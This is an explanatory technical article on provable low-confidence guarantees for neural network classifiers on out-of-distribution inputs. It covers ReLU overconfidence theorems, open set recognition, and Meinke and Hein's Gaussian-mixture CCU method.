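# Density-model guarantees of low confidence on inputs far from training data

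## Why ordinary networks grow more confident far from their training data

A neural network classifier sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes and attaches a probability to its choice. In many common designs, that probability can provably climb towards certainty as the input moves away from the training data. Other classifiers are designed to do the opposite, with a proof that they give no class much more than an equal share of the probability when the input is far enough from the training data. Most of these use a density model, a function that is high where familiar inputs are common and low elsewhere, to weight the network's output.

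### Scores, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

For a task with K classes, the last layer of the network outputs K real numbers f_1(x), …, f_K(x), called class scores or logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so only the gaps between scores matter. The classifier's confidence is the largest of the K probabilities. Its minimum is 1/K, or 0.1 for ten classes, which it reaches only when all the scores are equal.

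In-distribution inputs are the ones the task covers. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes in the training set, like a picture of a shoe given to a network that reads handwritten digits. Softmax has no output for "none of these", so the network assigns the shoe a digit and a confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) describes OOD detection as the double task of classifying in-distribution inputs correctly and identifying the inputs that should get no class. The simplest detector in the survey flags any input on which the network's confidence is too low.

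The usual measure of such a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly drawn in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a randomly drawn OOD input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, a digit classifier with confidence 0.999 on every digit and 0.99 on every shoe has a perfect AUC, although anyone who takes its probabilities at face value will believe that the shoes are digits.

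### Networks made of affine pieces

Each hidden unit of a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset, and applies an activation function to the result. For a long time, the most common activation function was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU unit is therefore either on or off for any given input.

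When the pattern of on and off units is fixed, every layer is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), and a chain of affine maps is itself affine. On the set of inputs that share a pattern, the whole network is therefore f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row for each class. N hidden units have at most 2^N patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions. Each region is defined by linear inequalities, one per unit, so it is a convex polytope, possibly unbounded. Convolutional layers, residual connections, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU all preserve this structure.

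As α grows, the points αx move outwards along the ray from the origin through an input x. Because each region is convex, the ray cannot return to a region it has left. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α the ray stays in one region, where a single affine map describes the network.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) bases its main theorem on this fact. The theorem is that if the matrix V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every x (all but a set of zero volume), the probability of some class at αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

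The proof takes a few lines. Let v_k be the rows of V in the last region on the ray, and let a_k be the offsets. The score of class k at αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k, a straight line in α with slope v_k · x. Since the rows all differ, two slopes can coincide only if x lies on a particular hyperplane, and finitely many hyperplanes have zero volume. So for almost every x one class, call it m, has the strictly largest slope. Its lead over any other class k is

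α(v_m − v_k) · x + (a_m − a_k),

which grows linearly without limit. The probability of class m is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). Every term in that sum shrinks to zero, and the probability tends to 1. It also does so fast, because a lead that grows linearly closes the remaining gap to certainty exponentially.

The simplest example has one input number x and two classes with scores x and −x. The first score exceeds the second by 2x, so the first class has probability 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). This is 0.88 at x = 1, 0.99995 at x = 5, and within about two parts in a billion of 1 at x = 10. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, the classifier's confidence would be far higher at x = 10 than anywhere in the training range.

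Hein and colleagues consider the row condition very weak and find it hard to imagine normal training violating it. If it fails in some region, the theorem stops applying only to inputs in that region. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident networks, does not fix the problem. It divides every score by a constant T after training, which divides the slopes by T but does not change the limit that confidence approaches.

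All of this concerns inputs that can grow without bound, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. An image with d pixel values is a point in the cube [0,1]^d, and every ray leaves the cube after a finite distance. As Hein and colleagues point out, a network's behavior at infinity therefore does not by itself establish how it behaves on images. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same problem occurs inside the cube.

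### Training against the effect

Alongside the theorem, they tested two remedies that change how the network is trained. The first, confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images and adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the network's confidence on them, which is smallest when the prediction is uniform. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. The second, adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET), changes each noise image by at most 0.3 per pixel to get the highest-confidence version it can find, then applies the penalty to that version.

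Outlier exposure, a closely related method that appeared at the same time, also trains the network to make uniform predictions on inputs from outside the task, but takes those inputs from a large collection of real, unrelated images. None of the three methods comes with a proof about images outside the training set.

The table gives the mean confidence that Hein and colleagues measured for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs from a hundred other classes.

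| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Blurred noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Neither method reduced accuracy. The test error was 8.87% for both the ordinary network and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. On noise, confidence fell to 0.1, the lowest possible value. On house numbers, the AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.978 with CEDA and 0.981 with ACET. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images, it stayed near 0.85 with either method. Training on noise evidently helps with inputs that resemble noise and with some others, but it is hard to predict which of these others it will help with.

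Inside the cube, the ordinary network was also more confident on some inputs than its average confidence would indicate. Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhoods of noise images for high confidence and found images with a mean confidence of 1.000 that resembled no class. CEDA lowered this only to 0.985 on CIFAR-10, while ACET, which trains against this kind of search, lowered it to 0.112.

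They then tested the theorem by multiplying all the pixel values in images of uniform random noise by α and looking for the smallest α at which the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks the median was 8.1, which takes the average pixel from 0.5 to about 4 on a scale where 1 is full brightness. For networks trained with ACET it was 45.3. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, ACET raised the median from 1.5 to 3 × 10^15, but on CIFAR-100 it made no difference (9.9 in both cases). So the remedy usually increases the α needed to reach 99.9% confidence, sometimes enormously, but doesn't stop networks from reaching it.

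As long as the architecture stays the same, training can prevent high confidence far from the data only by breaking the row condition, because the theorem holds for every choice of weights that meets it. A penalty on images in the cube can tilt the affine pieces and move their borders, but it cannot turn a straight line into a curve that levels off. For confidence to fall to 1/K along a ray, all K scores would need the same slope and the same offset in the last region, and the same would have to hold in every other direction. A loss computed only on points inside the cube does little to bring this about. Hein and colleagues knew of no way to enforce even two identical rows during training, and concluded that the architecture had to change.

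### What happens on unfamiliar images

Softmax confidence is useful for OOD detection, which it would not be if it always rose with unfamiliarity. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) examined this contradiction in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They noted that plain softmax confidence reaches AUCs between 0.75 and 0.99 on the common image benchmarks, and that methods designed specifically to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Part of their explanation is that "far" has two meanings. In Hein's theorem it means a magnified input, while in the benchmarks it means an unfamiliar picture with ordinary pixel values. It is not obvious that a digit with its brightness turned up should count as OOD at all.

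The other part is that a deep network's later layers respond to the features that tell the training classes apart. A picture that lacks those features produces weak activations, or an odd combination of activations, in the last hidden layer, and either tends to narrow the gaps between scores. To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels and fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had recognisable traces of digits.

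They also estimated how much each cause contributes to the remaining failures. Across five standard datasets, a ResNet18 (a common convolutional network) had an average AUC of 0.884 when they ranked inputs by the spread of the softmax probabilities, and 0.926 when they ranked them with a density model fitted to the last hidden layer. They attributed the difference of 0.042 to the softmax, partly because it extrapolates and partly because it also gives low confidence to familiar but ambiguous inputs. They attributed the remaining 0.074, the shortfall from a perfect AUC of 1, to overlap: the network maps some OOD images to the same place as training images, so no method that uses only the last layer can tell them apart. If the fitted density is roughly right, as this split assumes, runaway extrapolation is the smaller cause of failure on these benchmarks.

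Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a drift in the opposite direction. Using eight datasets of images and text, they compared networks' predictions on the original data with those on shifted versions, such as sketches in place of photographs. They also measured how easily a small auxiliary model could tell the shifted data from the original. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the predictions came to the best constant guess, which is the one a network would make if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each class in the training set, so K equally common classes would each get a probability of 1/K. The mechanism matches the one Pearce and colleagues describe. Activations shrink through the layers until the fixed offsets dominate the output, and in trained networks those offsets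 lie close to the best constant guess.

This does not contradict the theorem. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis restricts inputs to a ball of radius 1 and, for its main result, uses ReLU networks without offsets. In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every score by α. An unfamiliar input may start with tiny gaps between its scores, but a large enough α will make them wide, unless the top scores are exactly tied. Confidence therefore tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs within the usual range, where direction matters most, but rises far outside that range, where size matters more.

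The more serious limitation is that these findings describe averages over whole datasets. Kang and colleagues report adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network, as an exception to the drift, and Pearce and colleagues leave them out of their study. The high-confidence noise images that Hein and colleagues found by search are exceptions of this sort. They lie inside the cube, yet a hundred million random samples can miss them all. It seems that the theorem exaggerates the danger from a typical unfamiliar photograph, and that good average behaviour does not bound the worst case.

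### One runaway feature, and networks in groups

Outside image recognition, inputs often have no natural upper limit. A hospital record may contain a laboratory value far beyond anything in the training set while every other entry looks normal. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, adapts the argument to this case by scaling up a single feature and holding the rest fixed. The input again moves along a straight line and eventually stays in one region. The slope of each class score there depends only on the column of V for the growing feature. Ulmer assumes that V has no zero entries in that region. If the entries in the column are also all different, one score outgrows the others and confidence tends to 1, so a single extreme value can make the network highly confident.

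In the same chapter, Ulmer examines whether several networks together do better. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout averages repeated passes through one network with different units switched off at random. For both, Ulmer considers measures of uncertainty other than confidence, namely the entropy of the averaged prediction (how evenly it spreads over the classes), the variance of the class probabilities between members, and the mutual information, which is high when members make confident but conflicting predictions. The theorem is that, provided V has no zero entries for any member, all of these measures, like confidence, settle to fixed values as the feature grows, rather than continuing to rise with distance as one would want from a warning signal.

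However, a fixed value need not mean high confidence. Suppose that each of five networks becomes certain of some class in the limit. If all five pick the same class, the averaged confidence tends to 1 and the mutual information to 0, which is the worst outcome. If they split three to two, the confidence tends to 0.6 and the mutual information stays above 0. The result depends on whether the networks extrapolate differently, and ordinary training does not make them do so. In Ulmer's plots for a two-dimensional toy dataset, an ensemble trained to encourage diversity had less uniform regions of constant uncertainty than a standard one.

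*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020), the paper behind the chapter, reports a zero entry in V at only about 6.3% of the plotted points in one toy example, all in the same region. Its proof shows that the probabilities stop responding to small changes in any feature. That step also requires a single fastest-growing score, a condition the paper states only for the result about confidence. If scores tie for fastest-growing, the other features could still shift probability between the tied classes. Even then, every score along the line is eventually linear in α, so each member's probabilities approach a limit, as does any continuous measure computed from a fixed, finite set of members.

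### Newer architectures

None of these proofs covers the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its attention layers are not piecewise affine, and Ulmer adds that its input is a sequence of word-fragment vectors, with no single feature to send to infinity. Ulmer and Cinà also left open the cases of discrete features and of GELU, a smooth substitute for ReLU that approaches it for large inputs.

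Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, does more to limit this growth. It rescales a layer's activations to a common mean and spread, which discards most of the information about how large the input was. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. Without layer normalisation, the expected output (the average over random starting weights) grows without bound away from the data for some training sets. One such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set and every input. Small networks of ordinary width behaved in the same way on one-dimensional problems. Those without layer normalisation continued in a straight line past the data, while those with it levelled off. The result depends on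 how training finds the weights, since Ziomek and colleagues also prove that some networks with layer normalisation can fit the data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large outputs.

Bounded scores keep confidence from tending to 1, but they do not make it low. If every score of a ten-class network lies between −5 and 5, confidence can still be as high as 0.9996. Confidence falls to 1/K only if the scores become equal. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in radial basis function networks, an older kind of model whose scores are weighted sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of them, every bump is close to zero, so every score is too, and the softmax output is nearly uniform. They called proving a similar result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

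## What a guarantee of low confidence can promise

Proofs that a classifier has low confidence far from its training data differ in what counts as far, how low the confidence falls and which inputs they cover. Published results include at least five different guarantees. In the table, conf(z) is the classifier's confidence at an input z, and D(z) is the distance from z to the nearest training input, measured in the Euclidean norm or any other norm.

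| Promise | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| (a) No runaway | For every input x, conf(αx) does not tend to 1 as α goes to infinity. |
| (b) Ray limit | For almost every input x, conf(αx) tends to 1/K as α goes to infinity. |
| (c) Distance limit | For every sequence of inputs z along which D(z) goes to infinity, conf(z) tends to 1/K. |
| (d) Distance threshold | For a stated value v below 1, there is a distance r, computable from the trained model and its data, such that conf(z) ≤ v whenever D(z) ≥ r. |
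| (e) Ball certificate | For a given point x₀, radius R and value v, conf(z) ≤ v for every z within distance R of x₀. |

The first three guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they describe a limit and specify no finite distance. "No runaway" means that no class's probability tends to 1 along any ray. It is the negation of the failure that *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) defines for ordinary ReLU networks. For classifiers with an extra output for "none of these", the promise applies only to the K original classes, because the designer wants the extra output to have high probability far from the data.

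The result of Hein and colleagues on radial basis function networks is a distance threshold. Each bump in such a network shrinks as exp(−γd²) with the distance d from its centre. Let A be the largest total difference between the bump weights of two classes. Then no two scores at z can differ by more than A·exp(−γD(z)²). If this gap is at most log(1 + Kε), no class gets a probability above 1/K + ε, and solving for the distance gives

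D(z)² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) ).

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, confidence is at most 0.11 beyond a distance of 2.64 and at most 0.101 beyond 3.04.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives an example of a ball certificate. A classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 was given a picture of a chimpanzee, and the paper proves that its confidence stays below 22.7% if each pixel value changes by at most 0.01. The minimum possible confidence with ten classes is 10%. The ball contains every image that such changes can produce.

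### Which promises imply which

A distance threshold for every v above 1/K implies the distance limit. Conversely, the distance limit implies that a threshold exists for each v, but it doesn't provide a way to compute one. If some v had no threshold, there would be inputs at ever greater distances with confidence above v, so confidence could not tend to 1/K. A threshold for a single v, say 0.5, doesn't imply the limit. It keeps confidence from exceeding 0.5 beyond some distance, but confidence may stay at 0.4 however far the input is from the training data.

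The distance limit implies the ray limit, because moving out along any ray eventually takes an input far from every training point. The converse is false. Suppose a two-class classifier on the plane has confidence 1/2 everywhere except in a narrow strip around a parabola through the origin, where confidence rises towards 1 outwards along the strip. Every straight ray from the origin eventually leaves the strip and stays outside it, so confidence tends to 1/2 along every ray. But the classifier is almost certain at points on the parabola that are arbitrarily far away.

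If the strip instead surrounds a single straight ray from the origin, confidence tends to 1 along that ray and to 1/2 along all the others. One ray has zero area, so the ray limit still holds, but "no runaway" fails. The exceptions allowed by "almost every" therefore matter, particularly if someone is looking for them.

Ball certificates are local. A distance threshold r gives a certificate for any ball of radius R whose centre lies at least r + R from all the training data, since every point in the ball is then at least r away. But no finite collection of ball certificates implies any of the other promises, because the balls cover only a bounded region. The advantage of ball certificates is that they can apply much closer to the data, where neither a distance threshold nor an asymptotic guarantee gives a bound.

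### Useless classifiers that keep their promises

A classifier that always gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K satisfies all five promises for any stated value v of at least 1/K, but it is no better than guessing. Checking accuracy would rule out this classifier, but not one that is accurate with uselessly low confidence. For example, dividing all the scores of a good network by a million leaves every decision unchanged but lowers confidence on every ordinary image almost to 1/K. The resulting network has excellent ball certificates inside the image cube, but its confidence is never high enough to be useful.

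A milder version of this problem occurs in practice. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and penalized worst-case confidence around every OOD training image, confidence also fell on a significant part of the in-distribution data. Some of the supposed OOD images showed objects from the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case penalty only to the images where low confidence was easiest to certify.

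A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by being certain everywhere inside the cube [0,1]^d and giving every class equal probability far outside it. Such a classifier may be perfectly accurate on its own task, and it satisfies "no runaway", the ray limit and the distance limit. Yet if its task is to recognize digits, it labels a picture of a shoe as a digit with complete certainty. Stating a specific distance need not help either. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, so the Euclidean distance between two images is at most √3072, or about 55.4. A proof that confidence is low beyond a distance of 60 would give a valid distance threshold but cover no image.

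Promise (a) is weak even at infinity, because bounded scores are enough to satisfy it. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation therefore delivers it. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations with averages taken from the training data, does not, because those averages put no limit on what a distant input produces. If the scores never differ by more than g, the resulting bound on confidence is only

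1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−g)).

For g = 20, this is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ with two classes and about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁸ with ten, and a user would treat either as certainty.

A proof of low confidence needs to be accompanied by at least three measurements: the classifier's accuracy, its confidence on real images from inside and outside the task, and the finite distance from the training data at which the bound takes effect, compared with the distance of real OOD inputs.

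### Compact abating probability

The idea of making class probabilities decrease with distance from the training data is older than these results on neural networks. It comes from open set recognition, the study of classifiers that must be able to label an input "unknown" because some inputs will belong to classes absent from the training set. Researchers wanted to limit how much of the space without training examples a classifier assigns to its known classes. A linear classifier, for example, assigns a whole half-space to a class even when all the examples of that class sit in one small cluster.

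Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, express this as a ratio. Take a large ball S that contains all the known examples, and remove a small ball of radius r around each one. What remains is the open space O. If f(x) measures how strongly the classifier recognises a class at x, the open space risk for that class is

R = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

A value of 0.9 means that 90% of the recognition, added up over the ball, is in places with no nearby example. The learner minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the training error.

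Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, introduced compact abating probability (CAP) as a way to control the risk. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, restate the underlying definition. A positive function A is abating if, for every input z, there is a training example x* of the class such that

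A(z) ≤ Ψ(d(z, x*)),

where Ψ is a continuous, decreasing function of distance whose square has a finite integral. A decreasing function that levelled off above zero would have an infinite integral, so Ψ must tend to zero, and A(z) with it. The word "compact" refers to a cut-off. Wherever the value drops below a threshold τ, the model sets the class probability to exactly zero, which confines the class to a bounded region around its examples.

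Scheirer and colleagues used the idea to build the W-SVM, a pair of support vector machines (classifiers that fit a boundary around or between sets of points). *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) explains that the first machine learns only the extent of the known data and rejects any input to which it gives too low a probability. The second then compares the remaining inputs with the classes. In experiments on object detection and character recognition, Scheirer and colleagues found the W-SVM significantly better than the best existing methods.

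Of the five promises, the abating property is closest to the distance limit because it holds in every direction and depends on distance from the training examples. With a known Ψ and a cut-off τ, it becomes a distance threshold, since the class probability is zero wherever Ψ(D(z)) is below τ. It differs in its target, because a CAP model sends each class probability to zero separately and its probabilities need not add up to 1. A softmax classifier's K class probabilities must add up to 1, so the corresponding target is 1/K.

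Normalising class memberships into probabilities can turn low memberships into high confidence. Suppose that two classes have memberships exp(−x²/2) and exp(−(x − 1)²/2), bell curves centred at 0 and 1. At x = 10 these are about 2 × 10⁻²² and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, both negligible, but dividing each by their sum gives the second class a probability of 0.9999. As x grows, both memberships shrink towards zero, but the ratio of the second to the first grows without bound, and the probabilities depend only on that ratio. Bendale and Boult criticise nearest-class-mean classifiers for the same reason, because they compare distances to the centre of each class and then normalise as if no other class could exist.

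They also point out a drawback of CAP similar to that of the constant classifier. Their theorem shows that choosing a suitable threshold can reduce the open space risk of a sum of CAP models to any desired level, including zero. But at a threshold that gives zero risk, the model may recognise little or nothing beyond its training examples.

Later work on deep networks kept the same terms but measured distance between the network's activations. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) introduced OpenMax, which replaces softmax with probabilities that fall as an input's activations get farther from those of the training data. Its guarantee on open space risk applies in that activation space. The guarantee does not carry over to distance between images, because an image far from every training image can still produce activations close to theirs.

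Jang and Kim go further and require decay in only one direction. They use a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−W·h)), where h is the vector of features and W is a vector of weights. It tends to 0 as h moves against W and to 1 as h moves along W. To prove that the open space risk can be zero, they redefine open space as the part of the accepted region where the class score is below the lowest score of any training example minus a margin. A distant point with a very high score therefore no longer counts as open space. Under this definition, the risk can be zero even if confidence tends to 1 far from the data, which is the failure that "no runaway" excludes.

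### Guarantees on average detection rates

All five promises bound confidence at particular inputs. Another kind of guarantee concerns the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector catches. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives a guarantee of this kind. Its example is a system that sorts freshwater insects and should raise an alarm for, say, 95% of specimens from species that were not in its training data. This was the only earlier guarantee for OOD detection that Meinke and Hein (2019) knew of when they proposed their distance thresholds and ball certificates in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*.

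They assume two samples, a clean one containing only known species and an unlabelled one in which a known share a of the specimens are "aliens". Any anomaly detector can supply the scores. Let F₀(s), F_m(s) and F_a(s) be the fractions of clean, mixed and alien inputs that score at most s. Because the mixed sample combines the other two populations,

F_a(s) = [F_m(s) − (1 − a)·F₀(s)] / a.

Suppose that a is 0.1 and that, at some score, F₀ is 0.98 and F_m is 0.887. Then F_a is (0.887 − 0.9 × 0.98)/0.1 = 0.05. Raising an alarm for every score above that point catches 95% of the aliens and wrongly flags 2% of the known insects, even though no aliens have been labelled.

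Dividing by a magnifies sampling errors in F₀ and F_m, so the theorem requires large samples. To guarantee with 95% probability that the detection rate is within five percentage points of its target, the formula requires about 315,000 inputs in each sample when a is 0.1, and about 7,900 when a is 0.5. In simulations with samples of 100 to 10,000, Liu and colleagues often found detection rates below the 95% target when the samples and the share of aliens were small. If aliens tend to score higher than known inputs, an upper bound on a can replace its exact value, but this produces more false alarms.

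The detection rate holds however good or bad the detector is. A detector that assigns scores at random can still catch 95% of aliens by flagging 95% of all inputs, so the false alarm rate is needed to judge whether the guarantee is useful, just as accuracy and confidence on real data are needed for the five promises. The theorem also assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. It does not bound the score of any individual input, and it does not cover aliens found by searching for ones that escape detection, because such a search does not sample from that distribution. Bounds on confidence hold against such a search within the region they cover, but they give a detection rate only once someone measures how many OOD inputs fall in that region.

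## A classifier joined to two Gaussian mixtures

Meinke and Hein's method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), gives an ordinary ReLU network low confidence far from its training data without changing how the network computes its scores. It takes a weighted average of the network's softmax output and the uniform distribution. The weights come from two density models, one for images from the task and one for all other images.

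### From Bayes' rule to a weighted average

Suppose that every input comes either from the in-distribution or from an out-distribution. The probability of class k at an input x is then

P(k | x) = P(k | x, in) · P(in | x) + P(k | x, out) · P(out | x).

For P(k | x, in), Meinke and Hein use the network's softmax probability p_k(x). They set P(k | x, out) to 1/K, because an input unrelated to the task gives no reason to prefer one class over another. Bayes' rule supplies the rest. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the two densities, r(x) = p_in(x)/p_out(x) their ratio, and λ = P(out)/P(in) the prior ratio, which is the number of out-distribution inputs one expects for each in-distribution input. Then P(in | x) equals r(x)/(r(x) + λ). Writing w(x) for this weight and q_k(x) for CCU's prediction gives

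q_k(x) = w(x) · p_k(x) + (1 − w(x)) / K.

Where the in-distribution density is much higher than the out-distribution density, w is close to 1 and CCU returns almost exactly the softmax output. Where it is much lower, w is close to 0 and the prediction is almost uniform.

CCU always predicts the same class as the network inside it. For any two classes j and k, the difference q_j(x) − q_k(x) is w(x) times p_j(x) − p_k(x), and w(x) is positive everywhere because a Gaussian density never reaches zero. The averaging therefore shrinks the gaps between classes but keeps their order. It also can't raise confidence, since the softmax confidence is already at least 1/K. A badly fitted density can make the confidence in a correct answer needlessly low, but it can't make the answer wrong. Joint training affects the network's weights, so its labels may differ from those of a network trained alone. On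 CIFAR-10 the test errors were close, at 5.8% for CCU and 5.6% for the ordinary network.

No softmax probability exceeds 1, which gives an upper bound on CCU's confidence:

conf(x) ≤ w(x) + (1 − w(x))/K = (r(x) + λ/K) / (r(x) + λ).

With ten classes and λ = 1, confidence is at most 99.1% when the density ratio is 100, 55% when it is 1, and 10.9%, close to the minimum, when it is 0.01. The bound does not depend on the network's scores, so it holds for any classifier that outputs class probabilities, even one whose softmax confidence tends to 1 along every ray. Proving low confidence in a region therefore only requires showing that the density ratio is small there.

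### Two mixtures with different widths

Each density is a Gaussian mixture with 100 components:

p_in(x) = Σ_k α_k · exp(−dist(x, μ_k)² / (2σ_k²))

p_out(x) = Σ_l β_l · exp(−dist(x, ν_l)² / (2θ_l²))

The μ_k and ν_l are the centres of the components, and the σ_k and θ_l are their widths. Meinke and Hein derive the distance function from the covariance of the training images, so all 200 components have the same ellipsoidal shape and differ only in position and size. The components of a mixture also carry equal weight. That fixes the height of each one once its width is known:

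α_k = 1 / [100 · (2πσ_k²)^(d/2) · (det C)^(1/2)],

where d is the number of pixel values and C is the matrix that defines the shared shape. The formula for β_l is the same with θ_l in place of σ_k. (The paper prints a different power of det C, but this factor cancels in the density ratio.) Only the centres and widths remain to be learned. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this comes to 614,400 coordinates and 200 widths.

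After every gradient step, Meinke and Hein replace each θ_l with the larger of θ_l and 2·max_k σ_k, which keeps every out-component at least twice as wide as the widest in-component. The guarantee far from the data depends on this difference in width. In one dimension, with one component per mixture, both centred at 0, an in-width of 1 and an out-width of 2 give a ratio of in-density to out-density of 2·exp(−3x²/8). This ratio is 2 at the centre and about 0.005 at x = 4, where confidence with ten classes can be at most 10.4%. If the out-width is 0.5 instead, the ratio at x = 4 is about 10¹⁰, and CCU returns the network's softmax output almost unchanged. Equal widths don't work either. With an in-component at 0 and an out-component at −1, both of width 1, the ratio is exp(x + 0.5), which approaches 0 to the left but grows without bound to the right.

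The general argument compares the fastest possible growth of the ratio with the slowest possible decay. Let all 200 centres lie within a distance m of some fixed point, and let x be at a larger distance D from that point. Write σ for the widest in-width and θ for the widest out-width. Then

r(x) ≤ (A/B) · exp( −(D − m)²/(2σ²) + (D + m)²/(2θ²) ),

where A is the sum of the in-component heights and B is the height of the widest out-component. The coefficient of D² in the exponent is 1/(2θ²) − 1/(2σ²). This is negative whenever θ is greater than σ, and at θ = 2σ it equals −3/(8σ²). The squared term eventually overwhelms everything else in the exponent, so the ratio tends to zero in every direction and confidence tends to 1/K. For the limit alone, a single out-component wider than every in-component would be enough. Meinke and Hein require it of all of them because they turn the limit into an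 explicit distance threshold, and the factor of two stops that distance from growing without bound as the widths approach each other.

### The training objective

Meinke and Hein choose the network's weights, the centres and the widths together, by maximising the likelihood of labelled task images (x, y) and of unlabelled outliers z drawn from the out-distribution. The joint log-likelihood of an image and its label is log q_y(x) + log p(x), where p(x) = (p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x))/(1 + λ) is the combined density. Averaged over both datasets, the objective is

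mean over x of log q_y(x) + λ · mean over z of (1/K) Σ_k log q_k(z)
 + mean over x of log p(x) + λ · mean over z of log p(z).

Maximizing the label term, log q_y(x), raises the probability of the correct class by adjusting the densities as well as the network. In a ten-class task where the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss −log q_y(x) is 0.61 at a density ratio of 1 but only 0.02 at a ratio of 100, so training raises the ratio on task images.

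On outliers, the uniformity term, (1/K) Σ_k log q_k(z), is highest when all K probabilities are equal. Giving each outlier a random label would have the same effect on average, but averaging over the classes is less noisy. Replacing q_k with the plain softmax probability p_k in this term and the classification term, and dropping the terms for p(x) and p(z), gives the loss used in outlier exposure, so CCU contains a version of that method. Where the mixtures wrongly classify an outlier as in-distribution, w(z) is close to 1, and the uniformity term can be increased only by training the network itself to output more even probabilities.

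The two density terms, log p(x) and log p(z), reward the mixtures for covering the images. They involve only the combined density, which at λ = 1 stays the same if the two mixtures swap places, so they can't determine which mixture should describe the task. That depends on the label and uniformity terms and the starting point.

To initialise the mixtures, Meinke and Hein fit each one to its own data with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning points to components and refitting the components. They use augmented training images (randomly cropped and, for some datasets, flipped) for the in-mixture and 20,000 outliers for the out-mixture. A poor initialisation could prevent learning altogether. If w(x) is almost zero on a task image, q_y(x) stays near 1/K whatever the network outputs, and the label term gives the network almost no gradient from that image.

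The density terms can also be much larger than the classification loss. The log-density of an image with thousands of pixel values can be in the thousands, whereas guessing among ten classes gives a classification loss of only 2.3. Meinke and Hein therefore train the mixtures with a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with an initial rate of 0.1 for most of the networks and 0.001 for the one trained on MNIST. They also found it crucial to exempt the mixtures from weight decay, a common penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. Each batch contains 128 task images and 128 outliers, which matches λ = 1. Over 100 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR training images, training uses about 5 million outliers.

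### Gaussian mixtures or a stronger density model

A mixture of a hundred Gaussians models photographs poorly, and much stronger density models existed in 2019. Normalizing flows transform random noise into images through an invertible network and give an exact density for every image. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) generate images from a short hidden code, and generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Meinke and Hein rejected all three because they give no direct control over the density far from the training data. They also pointed to evidence that such models can assign high likelihood to images unlike any in their training set.

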